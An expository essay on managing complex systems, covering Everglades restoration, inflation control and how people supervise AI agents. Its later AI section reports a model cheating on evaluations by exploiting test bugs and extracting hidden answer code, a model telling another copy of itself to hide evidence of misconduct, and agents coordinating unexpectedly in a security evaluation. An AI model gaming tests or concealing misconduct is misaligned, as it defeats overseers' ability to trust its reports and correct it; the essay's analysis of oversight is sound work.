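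In a young fir forest, birds and other predators eat enough budworm caterpillars to keep their numbers low. As the firs mature, the thicker foliage gives the caterpillars more food and more places to hide, and after a few warm, dry springs they multiply faster than predators can eat them. The outbreak kills the mature firs, the budworms starve, and young trees fill the gaps.

Spraying saved the mature firs, so the budworm never ran out of food. According to *Systems case study*, the insecticide also killed the budworm's predators, and the forest stayed in what Holling and the forester Gordon Baskerville called "persistent semi-outbreak conditions". The province had to keep paying to spray or risk an outbreak across a forest full of mature fir. Holling (1981) found a similar history in the control of forest fires. Both programmes succeeded in the short term but left forests open to fires or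 outbreaks more extensive and more costly than any before.

The spraying kept trees alive and mills supplied, so it was not simply a mistake. But the province could no longer stop spraying without large losses.

Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, states the theory more formally. He combines it with arguments from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about failed government schemes, and from a 2006 review by the anthropologist James Acheson. Cox splits the theory into separate elements and links them in four causal paths.

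In the "enabling" path, a central authority adopts a technical fix because it has far more power than the people who will live with the results, and because its experts have professional reasons to prescribe such fixes. In the "suppression" path, which Holling and Meffe describe, the fix displaces whatever the experts' simplified picture omits. In the "panacea" path, the authority applies one fix everywhere, including places it suits badly. In Bali, for example, the changes that Green Revolution specialists made to rice growing clashed with local methods of pest control.

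The "lock-in" path explains why authorities carry on after the damage appears. In an example Cox takes from Scott, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with a single species of conifer, and the animals that had depended on the old forest disappeared. The foresters put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees, raised ant colonies tended by local schoolchildren, and reintroduced several species of spider, but they kept the single species of conifer that had caused the problem.

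Holling and Meffe's remedy is a "Golden Rule" that managers should try to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation in a system. In New Brunswick this might have meant keeping stands of different ages next to each other, so that an outbreak would soon run out of mature fir. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because it doesn't specify which variation is critical, and a manager may find out only after losing it.

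The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Holling and Meffe write that command and control "usually" has unforeseen bad consequences, but examples chosen because they went wrong can't show how often this happens. A proper test would begin with a list of control schemes compiled by someone who didn't know how each one ended.

The theory can also make it too easy to explain away contrary cases. The Dutch have kept the sea off low-lying land for centuries. In 1953 it broke through and killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, and the government responded with much bigger barriers, which have held so far. An engineer would count the barriers as a success, but a follower of Holling and Meffe could call them lock-in and wait for the next disaster, with no date by which it has to come.

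Cox's version is useful because researchers can test each element as a separate prediction. He also reports a standing objection to the suppression path, which is that managing for one goal may also protect the parts of a system that the goal depends on. Much of the US Endangered Species Act is based on this idea, since an agency that keeps a species alive must also preserve its habitat.

The theory also doesn't show that less central control works better. Cox points out that users may ruin a shared resource if there is no control at all. Local communities and private companies can also get stuck treating symptoms. Holling and Meffe themselves accept that people benefit from controlling nature. The budworm and fire cases give good reason to think that suppressing variation can be dangerous, but nobody has shown how often it is.

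### Restoring the Everglades

The Florida Everglades are an example of people trying to retreat from command and control after a region has come to depend on it. The wetland once covered about 3 million acres between Lake Okeechobee and the Florida Keys, and water moved slowly south across it. After severe floods in 1947, Congress authorised a huge drainage and flood-control scheme, and the US Army Corps of Engineers built canals, levees and pumping stations over the following decades.

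The works made modern South Florida possible. WGCU's *Assessment of the Everglades Restoration find some things going well* (2026) reports that they also destroyed about half of the original Everglades. Fertiliser from sugar farms south of the lake carried phosphorus into the remaining marsh, and cattails spread through it. The federal government sued Florida over the pollution in the late 1980s.

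Nobody could simply remove the levees, because millions of people lived and farmed behind them. The Comprehensive Everglades Restoration Plan, which Congress approved in 2000, therefore has to serve both the marsh and the people. It originally contained 68 projects, including reservoirs, constructed wetlands and the removal of some canals and levees, and planners expected the work to take 30 to 40 years.

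The first cost estimate was about $8 billion at 1999 prices. WLRN's *Progress report on Everglades restoration again calls for factoring in climate change* (2024) put the cost at $23 billion. Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says* (April 2026) gave $27 billion for the whole restoration. Part of the increase is inflation, and the totals may not cover the same projects.

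#### Learning by managing

Congress knew that the plan was only an outline, so it authorised "adaptive management", a method that Holling and other ecologists had developed in the 1970s. Managers predict what an action will do, take it, monitor the result and revise the action or the prediction. The central idea in *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) is to treat a policy as an experiment. Without a specific prediction, managers can't tell whether a result is surprising or discover that they were wrong.

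Without a proper comparison, managers may draw false conclusions. Suppose the phosphorus in a marsh varies between 11 and 19 parts per billion depending on the rain. If an agency acts after a year at 19, the level will probably be lower the next year anyway, and the agency may credit its action. Lee calls this superstitious learning. Experiments with controls and repeats guard against it, but they are slow and expensive, and there is no comparable system to use as a control for the Everglades.

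Lee concluded that adaptive management had so far been more influential as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems. He blamed both cost and conflict. Experimenting on an ecosystem also means experimenting on the people who earn a living from it, and the results may show that an official's policy failed. Lee thought the disputing parties should agree on the questions before an experiment began, but they generally had not done so.

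The Everglades plan has at least one good example of the cycle. Engineers built underground barriers to stop water seeping into a residential area, which allowed managers to send more water into Northeast Shark River Slough, part of Everglades National Park. According to the National Academies' *Progress Toward Restoring the Everglades* (2024), a review that Congress requires every two years, the extra water did much of what managers had hoped. But monitoring also showed more phosphorus entering the park during the dry season. A working group found that a main cause was sediment that the faster flow was stirring up in a canal, and the agencies began trying to keep the sediment in place.

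Since 2009, project plans have had to name the main uncertainties, what managers will measure, the threshold at which they should act and their options at that point. The National Academies judged this guidance sound but difficult to carry out. Once Congress has authorised a project, larger revisions are harder to get approved. A district commander of the Army Corps can approve minor design changes, but a major redesign needs approval from the Corps' headquarters, often with a new environmental review. Congress has to vote on changes that raise the authorised cost by 20% or more after adjusting for inflation.

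These rules make sense, since Congress shouldn't approve one project and pay for another, but they also mean that managers may know what to change years before they can change it. The National Academies found that information about results was also hard to find and interpret, because no mechanism brings together what the different agencies learn about each project.

#### Phosphorus limits met and missed

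Phosphorus provides the clearest numerical test. Florida has built about 60,000 acres of wetlands, called stormwater treatment areas, whose plants take up phosphorus from farm runoff before the water reaches the protected marsh. A phosphorus limit for water leaving these wetlands took effect on 1 May 2026. It sets a threshold of 13 parts per billion, which regulators judge over five years, and a ceiling of 19 parts per billion for any single year.

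In 2024 the National Academies found that only one treatment area met the limit, though the others were generally improving. Friends of the Everglades, an advocacy group that wants the state to buy more land for water treatment, analysed state data for the five years to April 2025. Inside Climate News reports that the group found none of the five treatment areas fully complied and all five had worsened in the final year. The state's water management district blamed heavy rain in June 2024 for that year's higher readings. The district's newer data, for the year to April 2026, showed four areas in partial compliance and the fifth far outside the limit.

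The district also reported that the wetlands had removed 81% of the phosphorus in the year to April 2025, and that more than 98% of the protected marsh met a separate standard of 10 parts per billion. Both the group and the district have an interest in how the record looks, but their figures are compatible, because the wetlands remove most of the phosphorus but the water leaving them still contains too much.

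The plan's $3.5 billion reservoir south of Lake Okeechobee, due for completion in 2029, can't operate at full capacity until the treatment areas have met the limit for at least five years. Even if they had all met it from the day it took effect, the five years would not end until spring 2031. The reservoir may also be too small. A report covered in *‘Crown Jewel’ of Everglades Restoration Is Too Small, Report Says* (Green, 2026) suggests that the Everglades need much more storage.

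The National Academies recommended in 2022 that Florida draw up an adaptive management plan for meeting the limit. According to Inside Climate News, the state still had not done so in April 2026. The agencies measured the right thing for years but did not decide in advance what they would do if the numbers stayed too high.

#### The eleventh review

The National Academies' next review, published in October 2026, found that work had sped up considerably, with seven projects or major components complete and four of them fully operational. But according to the Academies' *As Everglades Restoration Projects Advance, Defining Success and Assessing Outcomes*, the agencies' methods do not consistently separate the effects of restoration from those of the weather.

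Biologists use the nesting of white ibis, wood storks and roseate spoonbills to judge the health of the Everglades marsh, because the birds need water to rise and fall at the right times. WGCU's *Drought devastated wading bird nesting season in Everglades National Park* (2026) reports that drought reduced nesting in 2025 to its lowest level in 30 years of consistent records. The decline does not show that restoration failed, because restored areas might have lost more nests without the work. Nest counts alone can't show whether they would have.

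The review also accepts that the historical Everglades can't be restored. Managers have to choose between conflicting goals. For example, they close some water gates in the nesting season to protect the endangered Cape Sable seaside sparrow. These closures can flood tree islands that matter to the Miccosukee Tribe and to many animals and plants (WUSF, *The pace of Everglades restoration has accelerated. But is it working?*, 2026). The committee wants emergency measures for the sparrow, including captive breeding and moving birds to better habitat. If existing strategies can't bring phosphorus within the limit, it expects "aggressive and possibly contentious new actions" to be necessary.

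### How a central bank manages inflation

An economy poses an additional problem because its members can study the manager. Banks, firms and workers, unlike cattails, change their behaviour when an agency publishes a plan.

A central bank has almost full control over the interest rate on very short-term loans between banks. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) holds this rate within a narrow range, largely by paying interest on the money that banks keep with it. A central bank uses the rate to influence inflation, which it can only manage, because it does not choose the prices firms charge or the wages they pay. When it raises the rate, mortgages and business loans become more expensive, households and firms spend less, and employers hire fewer people. Firms then find it harder to raise prices, and workers find it harder to win large pay rises.

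In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for setting the rate:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

Here, i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation and π* is the inflation target. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds what it can sustain. The neutral rate, r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

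Suppose the neutral rate is 2%, inflation is 4%, the target is 2% and output is 1% above its sustainable level. The rule gives an interest rate of 2 + 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 7.5%. If inflation rises to 5%, the rate rises to 9%. This increase of 1.5 points for each point of inflation is essential to the rule. If the rate rose by less than inflation, borrowing would become cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and the bank would be adding to inflation.

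Taylor's rule described the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992 fairly well, but central banks treat such rules as guides, partly because nobody can observe the neutral rate or the output gap. Economists estimate both, and often revise the estimates years later. If output in the example was really 1% below its sustainable level, the rule should have given a rate of 6.5%. The economist Athanasios Orphanides showed that rules can produce quite different rates when calculated from the figures officials had at the time instead of the revised ones.

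Delay makes the task harder still. In an influential 2005 study of the US economy, Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans estimated that a change in the Fed's rate has its greatest effect on output after about a year and a half, and on inflation after about two years. A central bank therefore has to act on forecasts. If it waits for inflation to fall before it stops raising rates, it may raise them much too far, like the person in the shower who keeps correcting for an old temperature.

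#### When the economy reacts to its manager

Forecasts rely on past patterns, which a new policy can change. Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. In an invented economy, unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations. It falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation, because firms mistake the higher prices for stronger demand and hire more workers.

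In a country where everyone has expected 2% inflation for years, inflation happens to reach 4%, and unemployment drops from 5% to 4%. A finance minister sees this in the records and decides to keep inflation at 4% for good. People soon expect 4%, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays higher than before. The records were accurate, but the relationship they showed between inflation and unemployment depended on people's expectations, which the minister's policy changed.

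Expectations can also help the manager. If firms and workers believe that the central bank will bring inflation back to 2%, they will set prices and wages with 2% in mind, and the bank will need smaller rate rises to reach that target.

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

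Britain soon provided an example. In the 1970s the Bank of England tried to restrain the money supply with a scheme called the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. The banks arranged for customers to borrow in ways that the official measure of money didn't count. When the Bank abolished the corset in 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' books, and the measure jumped just after Margaret Thatcher's government had made it a central target. It overshot the target in both of the first two years, but inflation still fell from 18% in 1980 to below 5% in 1983, so the measure had lost much of its value as a guide to inflation.

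The banks broke no rules, but they met the requirement without serving its purpose, much as an AI agent may pass a test without doing the work the test is meant to check. Lucas's problem is different because it can arise even when everyone reports honestly and nobody tries to evade a rule.

#### The inflation after 2021

The inflation after the pandemic tested how much the Fed can achieve by setting the interest rate. In December 2021 the median Fed official expected inflation of 2.6% in 2022 and an interest rate of 0.9% at the end of that year. Inflation on the measure they forecast was nearly 6%, and the interest rate ended the year above 4%.

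The Fed kept its rate close to zero until March 2022, when inflation excluding food and energy was a little over 5%. With 5% inflation, output at its sustainable level and a neutral rate of 2%, Taylor's rule would have given a rate of 8.5%. Even with a neutral rate of 0.5%, it would have given 7%. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022. The Fed raised its rate to between 5.25% and 5.5% by July 2023, but inflation had already fallen to 3% by June 2023. Unemployment was 3.6% in both June 2022 and June 2023.

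Containing inflation was much less painful than some economists had expected. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who had warned of inflation early in 2021, said in June 2022 that containing it would take about two years of 7.5% unemployment or one year of 10%, but unemployment stayed far below both levels.

One explanation is that the Fed had little to do with the fall in inflation. Joseph Stiglitz and others argued that the inflation came mainly from broken supply chains and expensive energy, and would subside as these problems eased. The timing supports them, since most of the fall came sooner than the usual two-year estimate allows. Japan also offers some support, because its inflation fell from 4.3% in January 2023 to 2.2% a year later, even though its central bank kept its rate slightly below zero until March 2024. But Japan's inflation had not risen as high as in the US,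 and its government was subsidising energy bills.

Other economists give the Fed more credit. Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2023 that when there are more vacancies than unemployed people, a small fall in demand can lower inflation a lot. Employers then cancel vacancies before they dismiss workers. US vacancies did fall, from about 12 million in early 2022 to about 8 million in mid-2024, while unemployment rose only modestly. Part of the effect also began before most of the Fed's increases, because markets reacted ahead of them. Mortgage rates more than doubled between the end of 2021 and the autumn of 2022.

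Studies that separate the causes suggest both sides are partly right. Adam Shapiro of the San Francisco Fed classified price rises by whether the quantity sold had unexpectedly risen or fallen at the same time. In mid-2022 he attributed about half of the excess inflation to supply and about a third to demand. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found in 2023 that energy, food and shortages explained most of the initial surge. The overheated labour market contributed little at first, but they expected its effect to last longer.

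The Fed probably deserves limited credit for the early fall in inflation and more for keeping inflation from persisting. The second claim is hard to prove, because nobody can observe what people would have expected if the Fed had left its rate near zero. Higher interest rates can reduce the demand that would otherwise turn a temporary shortage into continuing rises in prices and wages, but they can't produce gas or unblock a port.

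Cox quotes a harsher verdict from Donella Meadows, who studied how to intervene in complex systems. She wrote in 1999 that "fiddling with the interest rate hasn't made business cycles go away". She is right, but she judges the Fed by the standard of full control, and a manager can do useful work without ending the cycle.

### What a manager needs

The Fed and the Everglades agencies both rely on a few aggregate measures. A price index combines millions of prices into one number, and a phosphorus reading reflects the effect of thousands of acres of plants. Managers need these summaries because they can't act on every detail. They also need a second measure to reveal damage the first one misses. The Fed watches unemployment as well as inflation, and biologists count nests as well as measuring water.

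Management actions take effect slowly in ecosystems and economies, so a manager who responds fully to every reading will tend to overcorrect. But waiting can also do harm, as the Fed found when it kept its rate near zero through 2021. Monetary policy is slow mainly because households and firms take time to respond. In the Everglades, the approval process also adds years beyond the time the marsh takes to respond, and a government could shorten that process.

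Ecosystems and economies both vary for reasons managers can't remove, so a good target has to tolerate some misses. Florida's phosphorus limit allows a treatment area to exceed 13 parts per billion in some years, but never 19. Britain's inflation target is 2%, and the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter only if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below it. In the letter, the governor explains why inflation missed the target and what the Bank will do about it.

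Finally, managers need a way to revise their decisions. The Fed's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year and can reverse a decision at the next one. The Everglades agencies can change how they operate a water gate fairly quickly, but a reservoir is nearly permanent once built. Flexibility is therefore most valuable before construction, when managers also know the least about how the marsh will respond.

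Revising the goal is riskier than revising the method, because an agency that is missing its targets has a motive to change them. The National Academies are right that the definition of a restored Everglades has to account for rising seas and a large human population. In the article that WUSF republished, Casey Darling Kniffin of Friends of the Everglades said that science should drive any new definition, and warned against moving the goalposts "just to claim victory". One safeguard is to keep reporting results against the old target after adopting a new one, so that the public can see whether the marsh itself has improved.

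## How people manage AI agents, and what they miss

A person who manages an AI agent has some advantages over a central bank. The agent leaves a log of its actions, the person can often undo them, and results arrive in minutes instead of years. But an agent acts much faster than anyone can review its work, and one person may have several running at once. The manager therefore has to choose what to check and can easily miss a fault in the rest.

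### From approving actions to managing by exception

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks new users to approve each action. Users can instead turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without asking, though they can still interrupt it. This is management by exception, in which routine work runs unattended and the person steps in only when something looks wrong.

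Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this change using two sources. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product that people use mostly for programming. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single action by an agent, from the public API that other companies use to build agents on its Claude models. The API sample covers many more uses, but Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions. Privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the records, so Claude classified them.

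Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. People who approve each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they stop approving steps, they object mainly by interrupting. This is plausible, but it means that some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals at the prompt rather than reflect closer attention. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. And people who distrust the agent may quit long before their 750th session, leaving those who were more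 trusting from the start.

When users have to approve every action, they may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. A tired user is still in the loop but contributes little more than the weapons operator who presses the button by reflex. This fatigue is hard to detect from approvals alone, because most requests may well deserve approval.

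In the API sample, human involvement fell as tasks became harder. Claude identified some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. Both figures are upper bounds. Anthropic checked the ratings by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported none.

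The agent's questions fill part of this gap. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

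An agent's question helps a manager by drawing attention to an exception, but the agent can only ask about doubts it detects. In the repository example, the agent had classed the accounts department's script as unused, so it had no reason to ask about it. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for agreeing on a plan before work begins, may affect the count.

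Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests they lost little by intervening less often. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its data show that experienced users prefer to approve less, but not how many faulty actions users let through with or without such approval, which a regulator would need to know. The study also covers only one vendor's models, and programming accounts for nearly half of the API calls. Programmers can test an agent's work by running it, while a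 lawyer may have to redo much of the research to check a brief.

Later figures from outside the company show a similar pattern, although they also concern Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses activity records that run to late April 2026. It counts supervision as low when the person is active for at most 30% of a turn. Among the shortest 90% of turns, 9% had low supervision, compared with 83% among the longest 0.1%.

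Part of this difference follows from the definitions. Jellyfish Research ends a turn when the person steps in, so the person necessarily does little during a long turn. Its records also don't show whether a person interrupted the agent or added information. Long turns with low supervision produced about 11 times as much new code as long turns with high supervision, but the number of lines doesn't show whether the code was any good. A long run also doesn't always mean a lot of unsupervised work. One agent ran for more than three hours mainly because it was waiting for an automated process to finish.

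### How many agents one person can manage

Once an agent can work alone for several minutes, its manager has time to start another. Robotics researchers have long studied how many machines one person can handle, a number that Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call "fan-out". It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula as:

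fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent works for 45 seconds, the median turn length in Anthropic's study, and its manager then needs 30 seconds to read the result and give the next instruction. Fan-out is 45 / 30 + 1 = 2.5. The manager can keep two agents busy, but a third would spend part of its time waiting.

If an agent works for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, fan-out is 45 / 5 + 1 = 10, because the manager can spend five minutes on each of nine other agents while the first one runs. Few agents work alone for that long. In early January 2026, only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

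The length of a turn is also a poor substitute for neglect time. If an agent misreads a request in its third minute and carries on for another 42, the turn lasts 45 minutes but the neglect time is only three. With five minutes of interaction, fan-out is 3 / 5 + 1 = 1.6, so the manager can properly look after only one agent rather than the ten they thought they could handle.

People can also step in too soon. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood found that simulated robots could run by themselves for much longer than they did in actual use. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can run unaided from the time its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated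 how many robots people could handle. The paper's own model predicts that the shortfall grows as the operator's estimate moves further from what the robot can do.

Even with accurate times, it isn't sensible to manage as many agents as fan-out allows. Ten agents that each need five minutes in every 50 take up all of the manager's time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, a limit that would allow seven agents in this example.

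The formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time. In practice two may need it together, and one has to queue. An agent may also wait because the manager hasn't noticed that it is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the 45-minute agents waits ten minutes for attention, fan-out falls from 10 to 45 / 15 + 1 = 4. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time in their analysis of a simulation where one operator supervised four military drones, the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators didn't notice which drone needed attention. Under management by exception, which should shorten the queues, it still fell by 36%. These percentages may not carry over to software agents, but the cause probably does, since a manager watching a screen full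 of running agents can miss the one that has gone wrong. A better display or agents that ask questions promptly might help a manager more than faster typing would.

Interaction time grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and switching between them is harder when their situations vary more. Someone who needs five minutes to help one of three agents may need eight to help one of ten.

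Agents may also affect one another, although the basic formula treats them as independent. If two agents edit the same file, each may do its own task correctly and still break the other's work. A fault in shared code may stop all ten at once, when their manager had planned to help them one at a time. Agents may coordinate even when nobody intends them to, as supposedly isolated OpenAI agents did during a security evaluation in July 2026.

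#### One operator and a hundred robots

A field trial seems to contradict these small numbers. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two "swarm commanders" in a US military research programme. The commanders took turns directing swarms of small drones and ground robots through a mock town at a training site in Kentucky in November 2021. On the main days of data collection, each swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones.

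The commander wore a virtual reality headset and gave orders such as "survey this building". Software could choose suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles found their own routes and flew home when their batteries ran low. In Oregon State University's account of the trial, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate their workload every five seconds. It classed them as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour out of 17. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots.

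This is consistent with the fan-out formula, because fan-out counts the things that need separate attention. A commander who sends 20 drones around a building with one order has one task to follow instead of 20. Someone managing AI agents could likewise give one instruction to 50 agents that each translate a different page of a manual, but 50 agents on unrelated projects would be much harder to manage.

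The trial's evidence is also narrower than its conclusion. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had premade mission plans. Other people changed batteries and watched for safety problems. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. This is a serious gap because the commanders worked in virtual reality.

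More importantly, the sensors measured the commanders' workload, not how many faults they missed. The mission also continued after the exercise put large numbers of vehicles, which cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, out of action. A company can't accept an agent deleting customer records the way the mission could accept losing one drone in a hundred.

### What spot checks catch

A manager who can't review everything can check a random sample, as a factory inspector does. Random checks help estimate how often something goes wrong, but they are much worse at finding rare faults than many people expect.

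Suppose one action in 1,000 contains a fault, and the manager checks 500 actions at random. Each check has a 0.999 chance of finding nothing, so the chance that all 500 find nothing is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The manager has about a 39% chance of finding at least one fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 checks, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%.

By the same arithmetic, a manager who finds no faults in 500 checks can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 6 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a week would get about 60 of them wrong.

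These figures assume that the manager recognises every fault on sight. A manager who recognises only half of the faults they look at needs about 6,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. Long runs of harmless actions make faults even easier to miss, because people are poor at staying alert for rare events.

A manager who finds one fault may have missed many others. One who checks 500 of 10,000 actions sees, on average, only 5% of the faults, and the other 95% have already taken effect. Finding one fault is still valuable if it leads the manager to search the log for similar cases and set a new limit, as the programmer did after the accounts department complained.

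Reviewing the actions that could do lasting harm usually makes more sense than checking actions at random. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would take about 80 irreversible ones, and a person could review each one before it happened. This takes far less work than 3,000 random checks and stops individual mistakes instead of only revealing that they occur.

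However, someone or something has to identify the 80, and in Anthropic's study Claude did this. Looking only for irreversible actions can also be too narrow a test. The accounts department's script was easy to restore, but not in time for the quarter's figures. Random checks of actions classified as safe are therefore worth keeping, since they can reveal whether the classification is wrong.

### When good results hide bad work

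Spot checks also depend on the manager being able to tell from an action, or from its result, whether the agent did the work properly. When the manager can't tell, economists call the problem "hidden action". An employer sees a salesperson's monthly sales but not the calls behind them. Low sales may mean laziness or a weak market, and high sales may come from false promises to customers. Paying by results gives the salesperson a reason to sell more, but also to make false promises.

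In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, paying for those parts can draw effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers paid for higher test scores may neglect things the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In a simplified version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure, t₁, and a task the employer can't, t₂. The employer pays b₁ for each unit of effort on the measured task and b₂ for each unit on the other. The worker finds both equally tiring, so the personal cost, C, depends only on total effort. The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

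b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

If b₁ is greater than b₂, every hour the worker moves to the measured task brings more pay for no extra effort, so the worker moves all of them. The worker will do both tasks only if b₁ equals b₂. But an employer can't pay for effort it can't measure, so b₂ is zero. To get both tasks done, the employer has to set b₁ to zero as well and pay a fixed wage, which works if the worker is willing to do a reasonable amount without a bonus.

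This result adds to Goodhart's law by showing that a school can be worse off even if the measure remains perfectly accurate and pupils really are better at the test. The harm comes from what the teachers stopped doing, and stronger incentives then make it worse.

The comparison with AI agents is loose, because they earn no wages and don't get tired. But developers train them partly by rewarding results that a computer can score, such as whether a program passes its tests. If nothing in training rewards readable code or care with other people's files, agents may get worse at both as their scores improve. This kind of training needs a reward, so it has no clear counterpart to a fixed wage.

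Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is easier to apply. They argued that the harder it is to measure a worker's performance in their main job, the more an employer should restrict what else the worker can do during working hours. For an AI agent, this means narrow permissions, such as the one that protects the payments folder.

The research organisation METR (2026) found a pronounced case of hidden action when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On its standard setup, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden source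 code that detailed the expected answer.

The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these runs. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but that removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

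A manager who sees only that the tests passed is like an evaluator who counts every cheat as a success, and would credit the model with more than 20 times the 11.3-hour time horizon that METR's usual scoring gives it. The lower figure is not certain to be more accurate, though, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly, and any cheating that METR failed to detect still counted as success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions may be part of the remedy.

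METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was partly reassured because the model's misconduct was fairly easy to see. OpenAI's monitoring had also caught incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR thinks the same methods would probably have detected more dangerous tendencies. But it would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Outside testers can't rule that out with an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

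## How a person and a machine share the controls of a vehicle

A driver and a lane-keeping system act on the same car at the same moment, so their commands have to become one movement before anyone can review either, whereas a manager can inspect an AI agent's work after the agent has finished. Designers can average the two commands, let the person command anything within limits that a computer enforces, or connect the driver and the machine to one steering wheel so that the driver feels the machine push.

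A person and a machine can also avoid having to reconcile their commands by taking turns, which is called traded control. For example, cruise control switches off when the driver brakes. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) counts such switching as a form of shared control, even though only one side acts at a time.

### Averaging two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave averaging a general form that they call policy blending. For steering, it is:

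u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_machine

Here, u is the command that reaches the wheels, and α is the machine's share of control, between 0 and 1. The person drives alone when α is 0, and the machine drives alone when α is 1. The share can change from moment to moment.

Dragan and Srinivasa think α, the machine's share of control, should depend on the machine's confidence in its prediction of the person's goal. One of their measures of confidence is c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the person's predicted target and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 at 30 centimetres and 0.75 at 10. A "timid" design raises α gradually with confidence and never takes over completely. An "aggressive" design takes over once confidence passes a threshold.

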